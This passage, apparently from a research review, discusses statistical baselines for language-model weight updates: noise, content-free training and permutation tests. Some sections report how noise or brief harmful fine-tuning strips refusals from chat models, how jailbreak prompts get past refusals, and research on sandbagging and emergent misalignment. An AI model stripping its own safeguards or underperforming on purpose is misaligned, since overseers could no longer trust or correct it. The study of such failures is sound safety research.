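The size of the score serves as the model's confidence in its choice, so a system could decline to answer when that confidence is low. Anand's main measure, AURC (the area under the risk–coverage curve), is the average error rate as the system goes from answering only its most confident cases to answering all of them. Suppose a model gets one of four decisions wrong, which is an accuracy of 75% whichever one it is. If the wrong decision is its least confident, the error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average 6%. If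 it is the most confident, they are 100, 50, 33 and 25%, which average 52%.

The noise was low-rank, was added to the same layers as the edits, and matched the finished update's norm in each layer. For the severity curve, Anand used the same kind of noise at five strengths. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, so guessing gives 25%. AlphaEdit computes edits by formula, as MEMIT does, and adds a constraint meant to protect unrelated knowledge. LoRA-gentle is the more cautious of two LoRA settings.

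| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Norm-matched noise | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.0054 |
| Noise, severity 0.5 | 64.50% | 10.37 | – |
| Noise, severity 0.75 | 60.50% | 10.77 | – |
| Noise, severity 1 | 56.00% | 11.90 | – |
| Noise, severity 1.5 | 52.50% | 15.68 | – |
| Noise, severity 2 | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.0876 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.1024 |
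| LoRA-gentle | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.1067 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.1636 |

MEMIT is the clearest case. It did as much damage as noise of severity 0.75, as measured by MMLU, and slightly less than noise of severity 1, as measured by perplexity. Yet it raised AURC more than noise of severity 2, which lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 points. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for MEMIT's effect on how the model weighs evidence.

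Another comparison used noise that damaged the model slightly more than MEMIT did, leaving it with an MMLU score of 56.5%. After MEMIT, the spread of scores on false claims was 62% of its original value, a ratio 0.366 lower than after the noise (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452). But the noise also moved the median score by 1.25, compared with 1.69 for MEMIT, so most of the shift in the median could be ordinary damage, and a study that reported only the median would have attributed far too much of it to editing.

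The result for LoRA-gentle depends on which kind of damage is matched. Anand emphasises that the MMLU score is unchanged and that AURC rises twenty times as much as it does under noise with about the same score. The noise closest to LoRA-gentle in perplexity is severity 2, which produces 82% of its rise in AURC. The remaining 0.019 is about as large as the variation from reordering the edits in the other LoRA setting, where the rise ranged from 0.104 to 0.124. Severity 2 isn't a fair match either, because it ruined the model's MMLU score and LoRA-gentle did not. No single noise scale reproduces both LoRA-gentle's unchanged MMLU score and its tripled perplexity.

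LoRA-gentle's perplexity may not measure damage. It reached 22.07 after the first 100 edits and rose by only 7 more over the next 900. The early jump might come from training on short factual statements, which would shift the model's predictions toward that style. The MMLU scores are coarse, though. They are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests about 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. A small loss could therefore leave the score unchanged, and the rise at severity 0.5 is probably chance.

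A separate test gave the model three retrieved documents each time, one correct, one outdated and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after LoRA-gentle. This test compared edited models only with the unedited one, so it doesn't show how much of the drop general damage could explain.

### A temperature-matched base model

Editing might also make a model less sure of everything without changing how it ranks its choices. To test this, Anand proposes a temperature-matched base model. This baseline divides the unedited model's raw scores for possible next words by one number, the temperature T, chosen to make it as confident as the edited model.

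If both answers are single tokens, this divides M by T. A temperature of 1.56 would therefore, without changing the weights, shrink the spread to 64% of its original value, the same reduction LoRA-gentle produced. It would not change AURC, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order.

Anand lists this control but reports no result from it. The findings about spread depend on it, unlike the AURC findings. One result counts against a general loss of confidence. A single temperature would shrink the spread for all passages alike, but the interval for the difference between MEMIT and noise included zero for passages that agreed with the model's memory.

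### When the matched model has collapsed

A norm-matched baseline is useless if the update it matches has destroyed the model. On Mistral-7B, Anand's more aggressive LoRA setting lowered the MMLU score to 21.25%, which is no better than guessing, and noise of the same norm destroyed the model too. When both networks fail at nearly everything, the differences and similarities between them have no clear meaning.

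AlphaEdit on Qwen has the same problem. Its rise in AURC is the largest in the table, but the edited model is guessing on MMLU and has no working judgement left to measure, so Anand doesn't count the rise as a result about evidence. Standard tests of editing didn't reveal the collapse, since the success rate of the edits stayed at 100%. Whether a run collapses can depend on the order of the edits. With the same 1,000 facts in two other orders, AlphaEdit scored 24.50% and 51.75% on MMLU.

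Matching on accuracy doesn't solve this. Once a model's accuracy is at chance, more noise can't lower it, so every sufficiently large noise scale gives a match. Both networks should therefore be tested for capability before they are compared, and pairs that have collapsed to chance should be excluded.

### Does matching remove part of the effect?

Damage is itself a result of the update, so matching it can remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose an edit raises AURC by 0.10, and 0.06 of that comes from the same disturbance that raises perplexity. Noise with equal perplexity might also raise AURC by 0.06, leaving a difference of 0.04. That difference would understate the edit's total harm by more than half. Statisticians give a similar warning about adjusting for variables that the treatment has affected.

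The two comparisons measure different things. The difference from the unedited model is the total harm, 0.10 in this example. The difference from damage-matched noise is the harm beyond what equally severe random damage would cause. A user deciding whether to deploy an edited model needs the total, but a researcher who claims that editing specifically affects the weighing of evidence needs the second figure, because otherwise a generally weaker model would explain the result just as well.

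Even so, the remaining 0.04 doesn't exactly measure the harm specific to editing. Noise may reach the same perplexity by disrupting other parts of the network, and some of its 0.06 may come from failures that the edit never caused. LoRA-gentle is a possible example, because the noise closest to it in perplexity also lost 25 points on MMLU. When two measures of damage differ this much, it is better to report both.

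### Random changes that help

Some random changes improve a model, although a severity curve treats noise as a source of harm. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) introduced RandOpt, the method of sampling noisy copies that Yoshihara and Hamade later modified. Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and counted how many of 500 noisy copies did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

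If noise only changed which questions a model happened to get right, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by luck. So the 64% share mostly means that noise of this size no longer harms the largest model on this test. The share of copies that improved by at least 5% also rose with model size, which is better evidence of real gains. The gains were specialised, since a copy that did well on one task often did poorly on others.

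*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports the accuracy of RandOpt's best single copy separately from that of a majority vote among its best 50.

| Model and task | Original | Best single copy | Vote of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 81.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 10.4% | 58.4% |
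| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 74.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OlympiadBench | 19.2% | 11.9% | 32.1% |

Across five models and five tasks, the best single copy gained an average of 1.6 points over the original, and the vote gained 14.4. Voting helps other methods too, so much of the gain doesn't come from any one set of changed weights. Some of the gain is also superficial. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points of Qwen2.5-3B's gain on GSM8K came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong.

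Whether anyone selected the noise matters most for a baseline. Unselected draws remain a reasonable null, although a small improvement after fine-tuning means less in a large model that often performs just as well after noise is added. If the fine-tuned model is the best of 20 training runs, the fair comparison is the best of 20 noisy copies, chosen on the same validation questions.

Selected noise matrices also share some structure, so they are no longer purely random. Zhang and colleagues split the 50 best noise matrices for each model and task into two halves and compared the main directions in each half. The overlap exceeded the chance value in all 25 cases, although the average direction was reproducible in only 10. A baseline made from the best noisy copies would therefore remove some of the structure that the comparison is supposed to detect, unless the real update were selected in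 the same way.

Noise can also restore abilities in models trained to underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging (Tice et al., 2025). A severity curve for such a model might show accuracy rising with noise. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains RandOpt's gains, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose public training data and procedure contain no deliberate sandbagging.

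### Refusals under noise and under fine-tuning

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo it quickly. To test whether random changes do the same, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to four chat models. They scaled the noise to each layer's weights, up to 50% of the weights' norm, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each noisy model answered. The models kept refusing over a range of noise levels, then abruptly began to answer. Their scores on three MMLU subjects declined more gradually.

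The main count treats any answer without typical refusal phrases as harmful, including gibberish, which probably inflates the count for the noisiest models, whose output was meaningless. But Llama-2-7B-chat stayed fluent up to noise of about 40%, and a separate safety classifier gave a curve of the same shape. In one example, with 25% noise in one direction, the model could still solve a sum but no longer refused to give instructions for making a computer virus. With the sign of that noise reversed, it still refused but failed to solve the sum. So even at a single noise size, the balance between lost refusals and lost ability depends on which random direction is drawn.

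Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat for five passes through ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.2% to 85.2%. This took at most 50 training steps, which probably moved the weights much less than the noise needed for the same effect. Peng and colleagues don't report the size of the update, so their results don't include a norm-matched comparison.

Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning updates to Qwen2.5-7B with Gaussian noise, rescaling the updates to the same norms as the noise. An official update, which they assume used data similar to the original training data, behaved much like noise. The update from one pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions, did damage at smaller norms than the noise did. With the update from ten training steps on harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly as the norm increased, while the other scores held up.

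In this model the basin for refusals is about as wide as the one for general ability, so noise that leaves general ability intact usually leaves refusals intact too, and damage-matched noise wouldn't explain the loss of refusals. In the Mistral model tested, the basin for refusals is much narrower, and noise can remove refusals without much harm to general ability. Losing refusals after fine-tuning would therefore be weaker evidence against this explanation in the Mistral model. The test has two weaknesses. The harmful requests used for training came from AdvBench, which also supplied the safety test, and the rescaling matched only the norm of the whole network, not that of each layer.

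Other experiments suggest that refusals are especially fragile. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to activations and found that harmful outputs rose by up to 27% while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that adding noise to weights or activations, or storing the weights at lower precision, can weaken safety training. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had the best average safety under noise of the four models that Peng and colleagues ranked. These two results may differ mainly because the studies used different amounts of noise, since every model in Peng and colleagues' study also failed once the noise was large enough.

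The effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stayed safe over a much longer distance along the difference between its aligned and unaligned weights than along a harmful fine-tuning direction. A curve for Gaussian noise averages over directions, so it can't serve as a safety limit for fine-tuning updates of the same norm.

Noise can also make a model refuse more often. Peng and colleagues tested six prompts that earlier attackers had designed to get past Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals. Four worked on the original model, but fewer worked on some copies with slight noise added to the weights, probably because the attackers had tuned the prompts to the exact original weights. Six prompts are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but a severity curve based only on such prompts could make noise look like a safety improvement.

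## Training without the content as a stricter baseline

An update that differs from noise came from some structured process, but that comparison doesn't show what the training taught. The mistake is easy to make with alignment training, which aims to make a model helpful and safe:

1. The update differs from noise on some measure.
2. The update came from alignment training.
3. Therefore, the difference reflects alignment.

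The two premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the argument also needs a third premise, that training without alignment content would not have produced the same difference. A content-free control can test this premise. It is another training run with the same procedure and the same amount of training, but its data lack the content under study. Noise can't test the premise because it involves no training. What counts as content depends on the claim. For example, Wikipedia articles contain information but no instructions to follow, so they can serve as a control for a claim about instruction tuning.

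### Unrelated checkpoints

The second premise can also be false. In the OLMo 2 1B example from the first section, the base model was not the true parent of the instruction-tuned model, yet the difference between them looked like a fine-tuning update. Trained weights are more concentrated than noise, and the difference between two unrelated networks contains structure from both.

Altaf detects such pairs with the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, treated as long lists of numbers. The similarity was 0.00 for this pair, but at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. If an update is perpendicular to the weights and ρ times as large, the cosine is 1/√(1 + ρ²). The true OLMo instruction update is 9.8% as large as the weights, so this formula gives a cosine of 0.995, the value Altaf measured with the true parent.

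The relative size of the difference is a less reliable check. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by about 141% of that norm, but the differences for the real updates of the code and mathematics models ranged from 89% to 156%. Their cosines were between 0.20 and 0.60, still far above the roughly 0.001 typical of two unrelated matrices with a million entries.

A high cosine doesn't identify the exact parent, though. The OLMo developers published checkpoints from three late training runs, and the last checkpoints of these runs had cosines of 0.991, 0.991 and 0.995 with the instruction-tuned model. According to the release notes, which Altaf also relied on, only the third run went into the final 1B model.

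### Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Altaf tested the missing third premise by training Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of data, with the same optimizer settings and number of tokens. The scrambled text was the Wikipedia articles with each article's words in random order.

| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5 | Energy in top direction | Stable rank, SmolLM2 | Energy in top direction |
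| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 0.097 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Python code | 0.094 | 3.8% | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Scrambled text | 0.042 | 9.0% | 0.009 | 21.0% |

In Qwen2.5, the first three values differ by less than 0.005, and the intervals for all the differences include zero. The value for noise is 0.436, so someone who compared the instruction update only with noise might have credited instruction tuning with a large effect that training on Wikipedia articles produces equally well.

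In SmolLM2, the data affect the shape of the update. Repeating the runs with another seed and another sample of the data changed each value by at most 0.0003, so the differences between kinds of data are not due to chance variation between runs. But the shape of the instruction update falls between those of the Wikipedia and code updates, so it is not distinctive.

Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, which Altaf found surprising and did not explain. The models learned it poorly, with an average training loss of 5.4 in Qwen2.5, compared with 2.2 for the intact articles. The update may be so concentrated because it mainly makes frequent words more likely. Altaf translated the strongest output direction of each layer's MLP down update into changes in word scores, and correlated these with each word's frequency in the training data. Over the last third of the network,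 the average correlation was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. Fine-tuning therefore commonly pushes towards frequent words, so this push can't by itself explain the extra concentration.

Scrambled articles also retain some content because words from the same topic still appear together. A model can still learn that an article mentioning a goalkeeper probably also mentions a league. Scrambled articles are therefore a good control for claims about grammar or reasoning, but a poor one for claims about topics.

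### Matching tokens or matching steps

"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of tokens or the same number of optimizer steps. In Altaf's runs, each step used 16 sequences, so

tokens = steps × 16 × average sequence length

The totals work out to an average of about 180 tokens per sequence for the instruction data and 480 for the Python files. With the same number of tokens, the instruction run on Qwen2.5 took 1,840 steps and the code run took 680. Altaf therefore ran a second code control with 1,820 steps, which used more than 2.5 times as many tokens as the first.

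| Qwen2.5-0.5B run | Steps | Frobenius norm of update | Stable rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 1,840 | 10.4 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 12.1 | 0.093 |
| Code, tokens matched | 680 | 6.3 | 0.094 |
| Code, steps matched | 1,820 | 10.1 | 0.114 |

The longer code run raised the stable rank by 0.020, about five times the largest difference between the three token-matched runs. So in this model, the amount of training affected the stable rank more than the choice between instructions, articles and code.

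Matching the steps also nearly equalised the size of the update, because the optimizer rescales the gradients so that a weight moves by a similar amount in each step, whatever the length of the text. Matching steps is therefore better for measures that depend on update size, and matching tokens is better for questions about how much text the model was trained on. Cutting the Python files into pieces of 180 tokens would match both, but the model would then never be trained on a long file. Using fewer files per step could in principle also match both, but would make the gradients noisier.

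The Wikipedia run is the strongest of these controls because it nearly matches the instruction run in both tokens and steps. However, the instruction run computed its loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token, so the token counts are close for the input but not for the loss.

### Overlap between seeds

Altaf also compared the directions of these updates, again using the overlap between their 16 strongest output directions. The overlap between two seeds shows how much agreement to expect when the kind of data is the same.

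| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Instructions and scrambled text | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Chance | 0.04 | 0.02 |

After subtracting chance, training on Wikipedia reproduces 64% of the agreement between the two instruction runs in Qwen2.5, but only 22% in SmolLM2. So the data influence the directions of an update more than its shape. It is less clear whether this influence comes from the instructions themselves, because the two instruction runs also shared a chat template and an answer-only loss, which the other runs lacked. A control with the same template and mismatched answers would separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

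Other studies have found overlap between updates with very different purposes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in the weights that are specific to safety. Useful and harmful updates overlapped the most, more than alignment and harmful updates did, and the paper attributes this to a general "learning subspace" that many tasks use.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-weight model, trained by reinforcement learning on different data with different algorithms. Of the weights in the examined block that changed in at least one of two runs, an average of 55% to 60% changed in both, depending on the matrix. Random placement of the same number of changes would give 37% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the excess to the base model, because the runs had little else in common.

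Some of that excess could come from rounding. Storing weights in bf16 hides small changes to large weights, so the same small weights may show up as changed in every run. Adding noise to the base model and rounding the result would give a stricter baseline than random placement.

However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of independent reinforcement-learning models were nearly perpendicular, so they hardly overlap in direction. Both results can hold because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights, but their cosine is 0.

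### Swapped preferences

Altaf's closest control is for DPO. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers, then repeated the run with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The prompts, answers and amount of training stayed the same, but the pairs no longer contained any overall preference to learn.

On about 190 new pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time (74% with a second seed), and the control did so 51% of the time. The two updates had the same norm, and their stable ranks were 0.053 for the real run and 0.055 for the control. The real update had an overlap of 0.27 with the control update and 0.28 with the real update from the second seed. Norm, stable rank and overlap were therefore almost the same whether or not the model had learned the preferences.

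This result is less surprising given how DPO works. Each pair pushes the weights towards the better answer and away from the worse one, and swapping the two answers initially reverses that push. If the pushes from different pairs have little in common, reversing half of them changes their sum but leaves it with a similar spectrum and in roughly the same subspace.

Neither stable rank nor overlap depends on the sign of an update. ΔW and −ΔW have the same stable rank and an overlap of 1, even though one might teach a preference and the other its opposite. The cosine between whole updates does depend on sign. Suppose the unswapped pairs contribute U to the real update and the swapped pairs contribute S. To a first approximation, the real update is U + S and the control is U − S. If U and S have equal norms, the cosine between the real update and the control is zero, whereas two real runs should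 have a positive cosine to the extent that they learned the same preferences. The cosine would therefore be a more sensitive test than overlap.

Altaf limits the conclusion to preference learning as modest as in these runs. Stronger training might change the network in ways that a half-swapped control would not reproduce.

### A classifier that separates training objectives

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) seems to contradict Altaf. Paul used DPO with reversed preferences to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either less harmless (eight runs) or less helpful (six runs). A classifier using only the norms, ranks and leading directions of the updates separated the two groups perfectly.

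The test set contained only five updates. If three belonged to one group and two to the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The runs also shared a single seed, used only 200 training examples each, and differed within a group mainly in length, so the classifier may have picked up traces of particular examples. The prompts also differed between the groups, so differences in the text could explain the separation as well as differences in the objective. Adding runs on the same harmlessness prompts with half of the preferences swapped would help distinguish these two explanations.

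A further result suggests that the classifier depends on the training method. A classifier trained to distinguish DPO updates from ordinary fine-tuning rated every update built by formula from activation directions as healthier than every DPO update, even though the models with those formula-built updates could no longer write coherent text.

### Shuffled targets in knowledge editing

Anand's study of sequential editing included a content control alongside its noise baselines. The control applied the same editing procedure to the same facts, but trained each fact towards another fact's answer. The questions, the set of answers and the number of edits stayed the same, and only the pairing of questions with answers changed.

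At 100 edits, one apparent effect also appeared in the control. Training with the more aggressive LoRA setting reduced the spread of the model's scores on passages that made a false claim to 0.45 of its original value, and training on shuffled targets reduced it to 0.49. Both models still scored above 62% on MMLU. Anand concluded that the effect came from fine-tuning in general and moved that setting out of the main results.

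At 1,000 edits, the shuffled runs had damaged the model too badly for a comparison.

| Method, 1,000 edits | MMLU, real targets | MMLU, shuffled | Perplexity, real targets | Perplexity, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, aggressive | 61.00% | 38.75% | 39.23 | 237.81 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 28.25% | 11.49 | 14.65 |

Anand attributes the damage to the shuffled facts being incoherent. If a shuffle can assign a city as someone's native language, the model has to learn the wrong kind of answer, which probably takes a larger change to the weights. Shuffling only among facts of the same type might keep the control usable for longer.

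Because of this failure, Anand's list of tested models includes shuffled versions of the aggressive LoRA setting and MEMIT, but not of LoRA-gentle, the setting with the clearest main result. The noise controls from the last section don't show whether the harm to the weighing of evidence depends on the edits' content or would have come from training on any 1,000 short statements.

### Random rewards

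In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of the random-label control is to give rewards that are unrelated to whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the rewards being correct.

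The effect varies widely between models. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, such as solving problems by writing code.

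Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that rewarding answers at random produced gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which memorised test questions can't explain. They then replaced the questions with random tokens and kept the random rewards. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised an OLMo 2 model's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, measured accuracy never exceeded 23%.

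A random reward therefore removes the information about which answers are correct but leaves the instruction, the format and the model's own attempts, which can be enough for a large improvement. The best runs are not typical, however. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best run raised a model's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points.

### The same prompts with different answers

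In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far such training moves activations along seven directions, including honesty and harmlessness. For one dataset, about extreme sports, they trained four models on dangerous answers and separately on safe answers to the same prompts.

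After the dangerous training, 7.4% to 26.4% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.46% after the safe training. But in Llama and Qwen, safe training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did, so most of the distance came from fine-tuning on these prompts, whether the answers were safe or dangerous. The pattern across the seven directions was more informative than the distance. A predictor based on that pattern predicted only 21% and 39% as much misalignment for the safe versions of these models as for the dangerous ones. GPT-4o wrote the safe answers, so some of the remaining difference could reflect style.

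A matched control can also produce the effect it is supposed to lack. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless one that has the same prompts and format. Harmless training usually changed behaviour very little, with an average shift of at most 0.090. The exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. Comparing the two trained models only with each other would have hidden this, so the control also needs to be compared with the model before training.

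The same principle applies to prompts. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) measured how worked examples in a prompt shift a model's activations. It used random text as a control because any longer prompt causes some shift. The shift beyond that control was larger where the examples helped more, which is the opposite of what the paper's "distortion hypothesis" predicts.

### Content that survives in unrelated text

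Removing every visible trace of a task may not remove its content. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (the teacher) to write better code. They then recorded the teacher's choices on everyday prompts where the original model was almost evenly split between two ordinary words. They trained a second copy of the original model (the student) only on 5,664 of these choices.

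The student scored 51.2% on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The controls used the same prompts and training procedure, with different choices of words.

| Control | What it keeps from the teacher | Score | Student's lead, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closely matched shuffle | Words used, and how often they differ from the original model's choice at each level of difficulty | 45.9% | 5.3 (1.2 to 9.6) |
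| Simple shuffle | Overall frequency of each choice | 46.2% | 5.0 (0.9 to 9.3) |
| Original model's choices | Nothing | 46.7% | 4.6 (0.9 to 8.5) |
| Random choices | Overall frequency of each choice | 45.1% | 6.7 (one run) |

The controls score about the same, so the teacher's overall word frequencies contribute little. The useful information is which word the teacher chose for which prompt. The intervals are wide, but in a repetition with five new teachers and three seeds each, the student beat the closely matched control all 15 times.

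The source of the data in a content-free control therefore matters as well as its subject. Everyday text written by a model that has already had the training under study could pass some of that training's effects on to the control. Everyday text from the original model avoids this, as do Altaf's Wikipedia articles, because the trained model didn't write either.

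## How many random draws are enough and what counts as a repetition

A set of random draws gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that the real update is no different from noise. The real value and the B random values are then B + 1 values of the same kind, and the real one is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. If b of the random values are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

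p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

In a one-sided test, the smallest possible p-value from B random draws is 1/(B + 1). One draw can't give a p-value below 0.5, 20 draws can give 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 draws. In a two-sided test, where the real value can count as extreme by being either high or low, the p-value doubles, so reaching 0.05 takes 39 draws. *DV-Lens* used a single draw for its random-column control, so its evidence has to come from the number of edits.

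A common mistake is to use b/B instead, which gives a p-value of zero whenever the real value is more extreme than every draw. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this makes false positives more frequent. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, b/B rejects a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The problem is worse with many tests. Among 168 matrices containing only noise, tested with 20 draws each, about eight would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. The extra 1 in the correct formula counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact for shuffled data.

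The correct formula is valid for any number of draws, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also points out when it recommends such tests. Using few draws only makes the test more likely to miss a real difference. Suppose each random draw has a 3% chance of equaling or exceeding the real value. With 19 draws, the test gives p ≤ 0.05 only if the real value exceeds all of them, which happens 56% of the time. With 199 draws, it gives p ≤ 0.05 about 92% of the time.

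### Why small p-values are cheap

Measures computed on large matrices vary little between random draws, because they depend on hundreds of thousands of random entries whose fluctuations mostly cancel. The stable rank of an 896 × 896 Gaussian matrix averages about 226, with a standard deviation of about 2 predicted by random matrix theory. The fine-tuning updates to the query matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B have an average stable rank of about 29, roughly 100 standard deviations below the random average.

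Averaging over all 168 matrices narrows the null distribution further. By the same theory, the average stable rank of noise, as a share of the maximum, has a standard deviation of about 0.0004. Altaf measured this average for two kinds of noise, Gaussian matrices and differences between random initialisations, and reasonably described the results as agreeing, although one was 0.434 and the other 0.436. An update with an average of 0.434 would be about five standard deviations below a noise value of 0.436.

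The satellite-image models show the same problem. Turkoglu and colleagues found that the overlap with the pretrained directions varied by less than 0.01 across 20 random draws. The real overlap was 0.62 below the noise average in CROMA's MLP matrices and 0.06 above it in Presto's. Both gaps far exceed the spread of the draws, so they would get the same p-value, the smallest that 20 draws allow, even though CROMA's gap is about ten times as large as Presto's.

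A z-score, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the draws, separates the two cases, but it depends heavily on the size of the matrix. The same relative gap in stable rank has a larger z-score in a wider matrix because the noise there varies less. Converting a z-score of 100 into a p-value is also risky, since 20 draws give almost no information about how often noise produces extreme values.

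It is more useful to report the gap itself, in the units of the measure, alongside other meaningful gaps. For stable rank, these could be the gap between noise and the pretrained weights, or between two training runs on the same kind of data. A few draws are enough to estimate the reported gap. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of 20 draws has a standard error of about 0.002.

Sometimes two draws are convincing. Altaf's two draws of norm-matched noise left Qwen3-0.6B with GSM8K scores of 4.1% and 4.8%, while the real update gave 64.5%. With two draws, the p-value can't be below 0.33, but a third draw would be very unlikely to reach 60%. More draws matter when results vary widely between draws, as they do for spectrum-matched noise with only a few directions, or for refusals near the noise level at which refusals collapse.

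### Noise draws, layers and training runs

More random draws make the baseline more precise but add no information about the update. The claim determines what a researcher needs to repeat.

| What varies | How to measure it | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise draws | Draw new noise and keep the update fixed | This update differs from noise of the same size |
| Layers | Resample the layers of one trained model | The difference is typical of the layers in this model |
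| Training runs | Train again with a new seed and a new data sample | This kind of training produces the difference in this model |

A claim about models in general also needs several models. In the seven satellite-image models, the overlap in the attention matrices was on average 0.28 below noise, and redrawing the noise would change this average by less than 0.01. But the models ranged from 0.50 below noise (Prithvi-2) to 0.12 above it (Presto). Counting each model as one repetition gives a 95% t-interval for the average of about 0.09 to 0.47 below noise. Turkoglu and colleagues trained each model with one seed, so the spread between models also includes an unknown amount of variation between runs.

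Altaf's intervals come from a bootstrap over layers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers with seven matrices each, it works as follows:

1. Draw 24 layers at random from the model, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all seven matrices of each drawn layer and average the measure over them.
3. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Each repetition must be a whole layer because matrices in the same layer are not independent. They receive related inputs and error signals during training, so an unusual layer tends to affect several of its matrices at once.

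### What goes wrong with 168 matrices

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on instructions gives a less concentrated update than training on Wikipedia articles. For each of the 168 matrices, she subtracts the stable rank of the Wikipedia update from that of the instruction update. The average difference is 0.004. Assume that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two matrices in the same layer.

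If she treats the matrices as independent, the standard error is 0.02/√168, or about 0.0015. The 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.007, and the p-value is about 0.01. But with seven correlated matrices in each layer, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4

The standard error doubles to 0.003, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.010, and the p-value rises to about 0.2. The 168 matrices contain as much information as 42 independent ones. The standard deviation and correlation in this example are invented, but the average is Altaf's. The layer bootstrap on the real data gave a similar interval, from −0.001 to 0.010.

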